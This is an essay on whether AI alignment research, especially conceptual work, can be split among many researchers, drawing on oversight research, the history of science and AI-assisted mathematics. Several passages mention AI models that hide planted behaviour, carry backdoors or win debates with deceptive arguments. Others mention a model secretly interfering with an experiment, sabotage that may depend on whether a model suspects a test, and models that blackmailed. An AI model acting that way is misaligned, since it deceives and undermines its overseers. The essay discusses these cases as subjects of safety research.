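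Researchers can use Anthropic's AuditBench to compare interpretability tools without settling those terms. An AI investigator, sometimes with an extra tool, questions a model that researchers have trained to hide some behaviour. Anthropic compared 13 tool configurations, some of which read the model's internals while others used only its outputs. Each configuration can be tested separately, and the researchers know the right answer because they planted the behaviour.

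Scalable oversight is research on how people can judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Somebody has to invent a method before anyone can test it, and Carlsmith counts the original 2018 paper on debate as conceptual research.

The testing is easy to divide among teams. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the same results. Another team could do this with cryptography. A third could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them.

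Leike includes scalable oversight among the areas where progress now has a measure. The measure is "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Researchers train a strong model using answers from a weaker supervisor, and ask how much of the distance between them the strong model makes up:

PGR = (strong model's score − supervisor's score) / (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − supervisor's score)

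If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after learning from it, and the same model would score 80% with correct answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. Because a program can compute this score, scalable oversight is partly an outcome-gradable task, and Anthropic has set teams of AI agents to work on it. A reader of Leike's post objected that a number like this doesn't capture the hard problem. Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025.

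Oversight researchers also study how to divide judgement, and many of their methods split a question that is hard to judge into smaller ones that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions remain fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a specially trained model implies about the next product. The answers are also probabilities with shared errors, which existing methods can't combine properly. Solving these problems would help with evaluations too, because people could then divide the final judgement of a model as well as the tests.

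### Theory and concepts

Mathematical alignment theory starts from exact definitions. In an example Carlsmith lists, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2024 to define when a model can be defended against backdoors, hidden triggers that make it misbehave. Once such a definition exists, one person can try to prove that a defence works for some simple class of models while another looks for a class where no defence can work.

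The smallest piece is often a lemma, a minor theorem that helps to prove a larger one. Anyone can prove a lemma, and the main proof can use it if its statement matches what that proof needs. Other mathematicians can check it, as can a computer if the authors write the proof in a suitable language. Carlsmith nevertheless puts the backdoor paper under conceptual research. No proof could show that the paper's definition of a backdoor covers the backdoors people worry about.

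In agent foundations, researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Work on a single example, such as the bottle cap, may be out of date as soon as the draft definition changes. Theorems last longer, but two theorems about agents that rest on different definitions can't be combined until somebody works out how the definitions relate.

Even successful definitions may need revision. Judea Pearl's theory of causality is a standard example of turning a philosophical puzzle into mathematics. In 2021, adamShimi pointed out that researchers at MIRI had argued that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted. Most of the theory survived, but anyone who had relied on those assumptions would have to recheck their work.

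Some conceptual work involves no mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues define an AI system as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They note that Carlsmith had earlier used the word more narrowly, for a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Gemini's secret interference with the experiment may well count as scheming under the broader definition, but the transcripts give little reason to think it meets Carlsmith's, because they don't show why the model behaved as it did in training. Two teams that counted schemers under different definitions could not simply add up their results.

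Many people can look for borderline cases at once, but a single definition has to fit all the cases they find. In a later essay on philosophy and AI alignment, Carlsmith describes how philosophers go back and forth between a proposed analysis and their intuitions about particular cases, and may revise either. Different people may reasonably stop at different places.

Carlsmith considers manipulation an especially urgent example. People will need advanced AI systems not to manipulate them, even in situations people don't understand well enough to judge. The systems will therefore have to extend the concept of manipulation to those situations in ways people would endorse. There may be no objectively correct way to do that.

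### Cases that the usual labels get wrong

Work on a precisely stated conjecture can divide as well as red-teaming does, even though it is pure theory. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proposed a rule which implied that four fifth powers of whole numbers cannot add up to a fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians searched by computer and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Many computers could have shared that search, and anyone with a calculator can check the result.

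A proof is usually harder to divide than a search, because somebody has to find a plan before others can prove its lemmas. Still, a large team could divide the work on a conjecture such as "every system that optimises, in this exact sense, also resists being switched off". One group could look for counterexamples among small systems while others tried to prove special cases. Much of agent foundations might become divisible in this way once researchers settle its definitions.

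A training experiment that lasts for months may have to proceed in sequence, even though it is thoroughly empirical. Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments usually run at the speed of computers and often need much less computing than capabilities research. But he adds that if ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, produced scheming models, researchers might have to try many different forms of it, which could get very expensive.

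Suppose each run takes three months, and the researchers face three design choices with four options each. If they settle one choice at a time, they need three rounds of four runs, or 12 runs over nine months. They could finish in three months by trying every combination at once, but that takes 64 runs, more than five times as much computing. If the choices didn't affect one another, 12 runs in a single round would be enough, but the researchers may not know whether the choices interact until they have seen some results.

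How easily interpretability work can be divided depends on whether researchers agree on what they are counting. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations. A separate tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each item, or latent, corresponds to one concept. If there were a unique and complete dictionary of basic concepts, a thousand people could catalogue a thousand items each and combine the results.

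Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a dictionary and found evidence against it. When they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some added information the smaller one had missed, so its dictionary was incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the latents themselves and found that many could be broken into parts. A latent for Einstein, for instance, broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

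A larger dictionary therefore finds things that a smaller one misses, but its entries are not basic units. Two teams can each catalogue a different dictionary quickly, but they then have no straightforward way to merge their lists. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposed an "atomic interpretable unit" as a new basis for evaluating these tools.

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for better units or choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. A team that wants to catch one kind of deception can take the second approach now and judge its tools by whether they catch that deception. But a complete account of a model probably has to wait for better units, because a team that starts cataloguing now may have to redo much of the work.

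### Hidden assumptions in ordinary experiments

A critic replying to Carlsmith argued that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The critic had wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources said about one millisecond and others about ten.

The critic then imagined a scientist who trusts only experiments. She suspects a faulty measurement, so she repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most give about ten milliseconds, but she still gets one millisecond whenever she repeats the experiment that first produced it. She concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method.

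The shorter figure came from timing how fast the chemical cleared from the gap between the cells, on the assumption that it cleared mainly by reabsorption. Nobody had questioned this assumption because nobody had stated it. The critic thinks that most of the chemical drifts out of the gap first, so the figure measured something else. He expects that some of Carlsmith's own examples of empirical alignment research also fail to measure what their authors believe, though he cannot tell in advance which ones. The sabotage scenario carries an obvious risk of this, because the rate of sabotage in tests may partly measure how models behave when they suspect a test.

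Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves much conceptual thinking, but he defined conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. If an AI system suggested that the chemical drifts out of the gap before cells reabsorb it, scientists could probably design an experiment to test that. The critic answered that this works only for suggestions somebody has made. A scientist can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper overlooks some specific thing, but has no comparable way to check a claim that nothing is missing.

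The example also shows that needing a new idea is different from needing to work in sequence. Repeating the two measurements in a hundred laboratories would confirm the same two numbers without solving the puzzle. A hundred people who each looked for a mistaken assumption might solve it sooner than one person would, since only one of them has to find the mistake and the others can then test it. But if all hundred found nothing, they still couldn't be sure the measurement was sound.

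## The argument that conceptual work must be done in sequence

Yudkowsky and Soares both think safe AI depends on ideas that a hundred people would find hardly any sooner than a few would. Their argument needs roughly three premises:

1. Aligning a superintelligence takes concepts that nobody has yet.
2. Those concepts come in order, because each builds on the one before.
3. Each takes several years of work in one person's head, or has to wait for a new generation of researchers.

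If all three are true, extra people bring the end of the work very little nearer.

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance at FAI?* that the most likely cause of failure was the "total serial research depth" that safe AI would need. (FAI stands for friendly AI, his term for AI with goals that are good for humanity.) He was thinking mainly of an AI that improves itself and how it could keep its goals through every change. He suspected that this depends on properties of the whole system that constrain every part. If so, the parts are hard to divide among researchers, because nobody can tell whether a part is acceptable before knowing what the whole system requires.

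Soares (2022) wrote in *A note about differential technological development* that, in the worst case, a field has to wait for a generation that grew up with a half-finished version of its theory. These people would know the theory well enough to work on what is still confusing, and be young enough to invent a new way of seeing the problem. He thinks this happened in mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

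Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, disputed the argument in the comments, and Yudkowsky gave odds in response. Christiano split it into five claims, said that none deserved more than a 50% chance, and gave the whole argument less than a 1% chance. Yudkowsky replied that anything looks improbable if you cut it into enough steps and leave out the other routes to the same result. Before 1969, a critic could have made the moon landing look improbable in the same way.

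He then merged two of Christiano's claims into the single claim that safe AI involves problems that require a lot of insight and are harder to divide among people than the work of cobbling together an unsafe AI, which can be done in many ways. He gave this claim odds of between 2:1 and 4:1, or 67% to 80%. He gave odds of 5:1 or 10:1 to the claim that the long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI. Multiplying the two probabilities gives between 56% and 73%.

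Yudkowsky's odds are about how well safety research can be divided compared with capabilities research. If safety research divided less well but still had room for ten thousand more people, he would still be right that faster economic growth favours unsafe AI. Soares needs the stronger claim that the longest chain of sequential work is nearly as long as the time left, because only then is losing two years fatal in his model of 1,000 person-years. Yudkowsky hinted at the length he feared when he told Christiano that even 80 years would not make him relax.

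### Could people manage without a full theory?

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. AI developers may also be able to work without a theory, by correcting faults as they appear and learning what works. Anthropic fixed blackmail by its models this way, without a theory of what a goal is.

Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI by 2019, told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that as a theorist he would most like to have a solution on paper before anybody builds a very powerful system. But he saw a large class of cases in which people never find such a solution and "can still wing it". They would try many methods, test their systems in exotic situations, and use rough stand-ins for human values. Even if that failed completely,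 he gave about a one-in-three chance that things would go well, because people might recognise the danger and hold back.

Christiano had also changed his mind about which concepts are missing. He used to think an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He came to think it could be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term wishes and leave them able to correct its course later. The harder problem was still unsolved, but he had concluded that people could put it off.

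Yudkowsky's premise doesn't require a perfect theory either. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept any method that produced a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't think current techniques come close.

The steam engine is only partly reassuring as an example, because early boilers exploded and engineers learned from the wreckage. Trial and error works if the early failures are small enough to survive and resemble the later ones. Those who expect it to be enough for AI usually add that people only need to align one model at a time, because if they can align this year's model well enough to trust its help, they can use it to align next year's. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect abilities to jump at some point, after which methods that worked on the weaker model will stop working on the stronger one.

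Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail by its models shows that alignment research can make a lot of progress without new foundations. This makes the premise that such foundations are needed less obvious than it may have looked in 2013. It doesn't settle the question, because both sides would expect ordinary methods to work on faults that researchers can reproduce in a model too weak to do much damage.

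### Christiano's dissent

Even if alignment needs new concepts, they may not have to be developed in sequence. In 2013 Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had chosen one picture of the problem out of many. There might be only two ways to build AI, one that turns out well and one that turns out badly. Or there might be many, and people who think about them in advance could work out which are safe. He argued that in some of these pictures, having more people work at the same time is an advantage.

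He compared the problem to building a dam. If the most important thing for safety is to understand the dam before building it, it would be odd to conclude that hiring more people makes this less likely because one of them might stumble on a way to build the dam without understanding it. Yudkowsky could answer that this is what happens in AI, where thousands of people are trying to build systems and very few are trying to understand them. But an imbalance in how many people do each kind of work doesn't show that the understanding has to come in a fixed order.

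In a 2019 interview, Wiblin asked Christiano whether it would be good if all AI research, including safety research, went 20% faster. Christiano answered that for alignment it was roughly a wash, because everything would happen in the same order but sooner. People sometimes cite this answer as a rejection of the idea that safety work is harder to divide, but it is weaker evidence than that. Yudkowsky could agree with it, since a serial project that really does go 20% faster also finishes sooner, and his worry was about safety research and other AI research speeding up by different amounts.

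Christiano disagrees more clearly elsewhere in the same interview. When Wiblin and Harris asked him where more people or money would help most, he named three kinds of work, the first of which was conceptual work on how alignment could scale to very powerful systems. He was excited for anyone with a reasonable aptitude for it to try, though he found it hard to spend money on. He also thought that having twice as many people in AI research, half of whom cared about the long-term future, sounded like a good trade even if it left less time to think about alignment. Someone who believed that conceptual work had to be done in sequence would be much more reluctant to give up that time.

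The list of necessary concepts can also change, as it did for Christiano. Replying to Yudkowsky's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that people might never need a theory of stable self-improvement. If they could give an AI the right values in a general enough way, it could design a new successor and pass the values on. Transferring values would then be the hard part, and Dai worried about it because it looked to him like a philosophical problem, and the world has far fewer suitable philosophers available than engineers. Today few alignment researchers think all other work has to wait for a theory of stable self-improvement. Since that theory lost its central place within a few years, the proposed order of work was probably a guess, and later guesses may be no better.

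Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that research on computer chips has so much money that it has probably gained all it can from dividing the work, while safety research had hardly any money in 2013. A field can contain a long series of steps that must be done in order and still be well short of the size at which extra people stop helping.

When Soares later made his version of the argument, a critic pointed out that all his examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among many people, as its rapid progress in wartime shows. Soares's defenders agreed, but replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, and that many engineers can help once someone has worked out how to do it in principle. The remaining dispute is about the stage before anyone has found a framework, and the best evidence about that stage comes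 from the history of science.

### Einstein and Grothendieck

Soares's two examples of work that had to stay in one mind, general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry, turn out to be quite different.

Einstein had the starting idea for general relativity in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He presented the finished equations in November 1915. Between 1908 and 1911 he published almost nothing on gravity and worked mostly on radiation and quantum theory, so the eight years were not a continuous chain of work on the problem.

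When Einstein returned to gravity in earnest, he needed mathematics that he didn't know. In 1912 he asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. Grossmann showed him the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854 and which Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had since turned into a practical method of calculation. Einstein and Grossmann published a draft of the theory in 1913. Einstein's friend Michele Besso helped test it on the orbit of Mercury, where it explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century that astronomers could not account for. In 1915 Levi-Civita wrote to Einstein, pointing out errors in one of Einstein's proofs. In the last weeks before Einstein completed the theory, David Hilbert was working on the same equations in Göttingen.

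Einstein had plenty of help, but very little of it involved dividing up the main problem. Grossmann brought him a mathematical tool that already existed. Nobody else was developing Einstein's physical idea alongside him, and it is hard to see how ten more mathematicians like Grossmann would have produced the theory much sooner, which supports Soares's argument.

The slowest part of Einstein's work on general relativity gives less support to the argument that conceptual work must be done in sequence. His notebook from 1912 and 1913 shows that he and Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then gave them up for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Einstein didn't return to them until late 1915. More people checking those reasons might have saved over two years, although Grossmann was a good mathematician working directly with Einstein and didn't catch the mistake.

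Grothendieck's project looks much more like a team effort. Jean-Pierre Serre had brought a key tool, the theory of sheaves, into algebraic geometry in 1955, and the two exchanged ideas by letter for years. From 1960 Grothendieck ran a seminar near Paris in which colleagues and students developed different parts of the theory and wrote them up. Jean Dieudonné wrote the main treatise with him. Michael Artin and Jean-Louis Verdier worked with him on étale cohomology, which he wanted to use to prove a set of conjectures that André Weil had published in 1949. His student Pierre Deligne proved the last of these in 1973, using an approach Grothendieck had not planned.

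Here a dozen or more first-rate people worked in the same direction, which Soares says he has failed to get alignment researchers to do. They could do it because Grothendieck had a vision of the whole and explained it to them every week. When he left his institute in 1970, the treatise stopped at four of its thirteen planned chapters. Even with this help, it took 24 years to prove all of Weil's conjectures.

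Soares also picked cases that people remember as the work of one person. Quantum mechanics needed concepts at least as strange as those of general relativity, but Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Pascual Jordan, Erwin Schrödinger, Paul Dirac and others developed its central ideas between 1925 and 1927, working in several cities and responding quickly to one another. This could count as fast parallel progress, or as a 25-year wait if measured from 1900, when Max Planck introduced the quantum. Experimenters kept supplying new facts about atoms during those years, whereas a theorist of superintelligence has no such supply of facts.

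None of these cases shows what would have happened with more or fewer people. They make it plausible that new concepts often take a decade or more, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a lone thinker has to come up with them.

### Two studies of many scientists

Soares's idea about generations resembles Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared their narrow research areas with similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. The timing of such deaths has little to do with how promising an area is, so differences between the two groups of areas are good evidence of what the deaths caused.

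After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the scientist's area, while everyone else published a little over 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the new authors came from outside the area, and few were established rivals within it. The dead scientists had seldom been in a position to block anyone's funding or publications, so outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

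This fits the claim that established researchers can hold back new ways of seeing a problem. But the newcomers arrived within a few years and already had careers elsewhere, so the areas did not have to wait for a new generation of researchers. The 8% increase is also modest. Alignment seems to have the opposite problem, since in Soares's account newcomers are not shy of the field's leaders and set off in their own directions almost at once.

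Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at the size of teams in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and gave each one a score based on what later work cited:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a paper, *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, *D* is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point, while a score near −1 means that they treat it as one more step in an existing line of work.

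A typical paper with 50 authors ranked about 70 percentiles lower in disruptiveness than one with a single author. Papers by one author were as likely as those by five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. The same people also tended to score lower when they worked in larger teams, so the gap isn't only due to who joins large teams. Large teams mostly built on recent, popular work and got attention quickly, while small teams drew on older work and often waited longer for recognition.

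One weakness of the score is that a long reference list lowers D whatever the paper contains, because later authors have more chances to cite one of the references. A disruptive paper can also be wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that a laboratory looking for new concepts should be wary of putting 50 people on one project.

This is much weaker evidence about whether the field as a whole can use more people. Fifty theorists could form 25 pairs, and nothing in these data suggests that 25 pairs make no more discoveries than one pair. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on how long a field takes to reach a particular result, which neither study measured.

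### Why leading alignment researchers don't stack

Soares takes his most direct evidence from the alignment field itself. In a 2023 essay, he says that researchers "stack" if, for example, four times as many of them finish a job in about a quarter of the time, and he thinks that leading alignment researchers don't. He says that Yudkowsky and Christiano gain nothing from each other's programmes, that John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither of them, that adamShimi's sped up none of those three, and that Vanessa Kosoy's work on the mathematics of learning agents doesn't overlap with that of the other four.

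A leader can sometimes find a partner who sees the problem the same way, and Soares guesses that partners and practical support can make one person about twice as fast. He also tried several times to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and failed. He thinks this is because there are a huge number of possible approaches and few people have a useful intuition about which to pursue. Each new person with such an intuition is therefore likely to pursue a different approach.

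He illustrates the danger with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years. Adding leaders then saves no time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every path takes exactly 30 years, as the table below shows. In the third column, a researcher has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long the work has gone on, and needs 30 years on average. In the fourth, nobody can succeed in the first 20 years, and after that success takes another ten years on average.

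| Researchers on separate paths | Years to first success, all paths take 30 | No minimum time | Minimum of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

If the work has no minimum time, four researchers who never speak to each other succeed in a quarter of the time one would need, the same as if their efforts had added up perfectly. If the work takes at least 20 years, a hundred of them save less than ten years. Soares acknowledges that real paths differ in length and that extra people help at least a little. How much they help depends on how short the shortest path could be, which nobody knows.

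The model also assumes that every approach works. If each approach instead has an independent 10% chance of being right, ten researchers pursuing different ones have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. It then makes sense for them to work separately, even if this saves no time.

Soares's sample has a problem too. He counts people with the vision and drive to open a promising direction and sets aside those who do incremental work, so somebody who joined Christiano's programme and moved it forward would be less likely to make his list. His selection may account for some of the failure to stack.

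The failures he saw firsthand are harder to dismiss, but they have another possible explanation. Alignment is a young field whose leading researchers share few foundations, and much of what they know is not written down. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that it was nowhere close to a normal academic field. He said people disagreed more, had less common sense to fall back on, and lacked a mature method of inquiry that everybody expected to make progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists many messy disagreements between Christiano and MIRI that nobody has made precise. Researchers find it hard to build on each other's work when they can't say exactly where they disagree.

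Habits and incentives may add to this. Academic reviewers usually object when an author ignores earlier work, but on the forums where much of alignment theory first appeared, a writer could get more attention by inventing a new framework than by extending someone else's. Getting several strong-willed researchers to follow one plan is also a management problem that even experienced managers often fail to solve.

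Leading researchers can be expected to keep diverging for as long as new ideas arrive if the space of ideas is too large, but to begin converging as they write down and test more of them if the field is just young. Some sign of convergence appeared as early as 2019. Christiano was then working on debate and amplification, two methods of scalable oversight. In amplification, several copies of a weaker AI help a person supervise a stronger one. He said that the people who had started from each idea were now running experiments similar to the other group's, and that the gap between OpenAI's thinking and DeepMind's had also narrowed. AI Impacts also reports his view that amplification probably shares subproblems with whatever matters later, even if it turns out not to be the answer.

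However, these groups had experiments to argue about. Agent foundations has far fewer, so its researchers may take much longer to converge, and the example can't show that they ever will.

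## Ways to make conceptual work take fewer years

If each new concept takes years of one person's thought, adding researchers who work in the same way won't produce concepts much sooner, but working differently might. People have tried splitting long lines of thought into small questions, handing parts of a theory to specialists from other fields, and running many attempts in parallel. They can also try to get more thinking out of a single mind, which seemed likely to bring only modest gains until AI systems began proving famous theorems this year.

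### Splitting a line of thought into small questions

Ought (2018), a nonprofit research group, set out to learn whether people can answer difficult questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the larger question. The hypothesis that they can is called the factored cognition hypothesis. Its strongest form implies that many strangers, each working for 15 minutes, could work out anything that one person could in years.

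If that were true, splitting up questions could save an enormous amount of time. Suppose every question splits into ten smaller ones, for six levels. At the bottom are a million questions, which at 15 minutes each come to about 125 person-years of work. But the longest chain has only 13 steps: six rounds of splitting, one of answering and six of combining the answers. With enough people, the whole process would take three and a quarter hours.

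Ought tried this with human participants. In 2019 it stopped asking them to produce answers and had them evaluate experts' work instead. More than 60 people took part, working over 150 hours a week in total. Judges in these experiments could read only about 650 characters. In January 2020 Ought described an experiment with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and had to decide whether that step was sound.

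Participants caught some bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

Errors add up quickly in this kind of scheme. If each judge is right about a step 80% of the time, the chance that five judges, each checking one step, all approve a sound five-step argument is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Having five judges vote on every step would take five times the labour and raise that chance to 74%, provided the judges make their mistakes independently.

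Some bad arguments also have no step that looks bad. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, perhaps not even the author. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, yet anyone who checks a single step will reasonably approve it.

Later experiments replaced the participants with language models and got better results on some tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as one by a person who had read the book, but many read more like lists of events. Ought's own *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) split questions about scientific papers into smaller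 ones and corrected the steps that failed. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial.

People can summarise a novel or find a placebo without a new concept. Dividing up the search for a definition of "goal" would first require knowing which smaller questions to ask, and a theorist who knew that would already have done much of the work.

Splitting up a problem works far better if a computer can check the pieces. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Working in parallel, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

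Andrew Wiles worked on the original proof for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret, and completed it with Richard Taylor's help in 1994. The agents already knew how the proof went, so their eleven days show how quickly a team can carry out an existing plan.

### Handing problems to specialists

When Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, Grossmann showed him a theory that others had spent decades building. Alignment researchers may save years in the same way, if they can describe what they need to people who already have the tools.

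The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has organised its research agenda around this idea since 2025. The team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify. It then tries to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist can work on without learning the whole field of alignment. The Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund, lists such problems for people in fields including cryptography, complexity theory, economics, learning theory and cognitive science.

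One of the team's safety cases relies on debate between AI systems. It has four main claims: that training has made the system good at debating, that a good debater is mostly honest, that the system will stay honest after release, and that its users can tolerate an occasional error. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, because a dishonest debater could win by hiding the flaw in its argument.

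Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras treated that threat as a problem in complexity theory and game theory. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), they proposed new rules for the debate and proved that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. Other theorists can check the proof or try to weaken the assumptions without having an opinion on superintelligence. Alignment researchers still have to decide whether the assumptions hold for the questions people will actually ask.

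Mathematicians have tested how far strangers can share the work on a theoretical problem. In 2009 Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a simpler proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments on the blog and found a simpler proof. This was the first Polymath project, and later ones had mixed results.

The eighth Polymath project began after Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants divided Zhang's argument into parts, improved each one, and within a few months had reduced the bound to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that gave 600. Terence Tao independently found much the same method. The group adopted Maynard's method and lowered the bound to 246 in 2014.

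Individuals made the two big conceptual advances, while the group was very good at getting the most out of each. The group strengthened Maynard's result within months, and it helped that everybody could see one number going down.

The fifth project worked on a problem posed by Paul Erdős in 2010 and stalled. Tao solved it in 2015 by combining a reduction that the group had found with a new theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. More volunteers in 2010 would probably not have helped much, because the missing theorem came from research on another question. But the group's work made the last part of the job short once the theorem existed.

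Lean has made this kind of collaboration easier. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians use it to work with people they have never met. They don't have to trust a stranger's lemma, because the computer checks it. At one workshop, participants spent five eight-hour days proving the lemmas they needed for the prime number theorem. Later projects can reuse these lemmas.

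All of this depends on somebody first writing down a good problem, which takes work even in mathematics. Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them unclear. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before posting it on a public list, even though he had Erdős's statements to start from.

In the early 2010s, MIRI tried to divide alignment into mathematical problems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online discussion, one participant judged many of these problems either ill-defined or too hard. An example is the "counterlogical", a statement about what would follow if some provable mathematical fact were false. A theory of decisions seems to need counterlogicals, because an agent that is a computer program has to consider what would happen if the program gave a different output from the one it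 provably gives. No such situation exists, so even listing the properties that counterlogicals should have requires philosophical progress.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, went further in the same discussion and doubted that anyone can usefully direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. That seems too pessimistic given the theorem on debate, but it may be right about agent foundations, where researchers still disagree about what the parts are.

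### A hundred attempts at once

When a problem can't be divided, a hundred people can still each attempt all of it, and the field can keep the best answer. The benefit depends on how much the attempts differ in value.

Suppose an average attempt is worth 10 points. In one case, values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, so nearly all attempts are worth between 4 and 16 points. In the other, values follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance that an attempt is worth more than x is (5/x)², for any x above 5. Half of these attempts are worth less than about 7 points, but one in a hundred is worth more than 50.

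The chance that all n attempts fall below x is the chance that one does, raised to the power n. The expected value of the best attempt follows from that:

| Independent attempts | Expected best, normal | Expected best, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 28.4 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 88.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.7 | 280 |

Under the normal distribution, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only two points. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the best of n attempts is roughly 5√(πn), so a hundred times as many attempts give a result about ten times as good. If research ideas resemble the heavy-tailed case, as the citation counts of scientific papers do, then funding a hundred theorists who work independently could be an excellent use of money.

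Adding more theorists would not make any of them faster. If a serious attempt takes five years, a hundred theorists will have no answer in year four and one worth 88.7 points in year five.

The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the best attempt, which is especially hard in conceptual work. Suppose judges rank attempts by scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with their true value. In the normal case, the attempt they choose out of 100 will be worth 13.8 points on average, less than the one a perfect judge would choose out of ten.

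Independence is hard to guarantee too, since a hundred people who trained in the same small field may all overlook the same possibility.

OpenAI has tried something similar on a large scale in mathematics, where others can check the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October 6 release that reported full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. The company said that almost all of the solutions came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

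Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 per success. OpenAI could afford a 9% success rate because failures were cheap and fairly easy to identify. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

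### More thinking from one mind

Yudkowsky had argued that economic growth is bad for AI safety because safety research is harder to divide among people than other AI research. Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, replied that even if he was right about that, growth should help safety. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy means that each person gets more done. For example, self-driving cars and better coffee lids both leave more of the day for research. One researcher can then do in sequence the work that several people used to share, as if that researcher had a longer career before a beginner took over.

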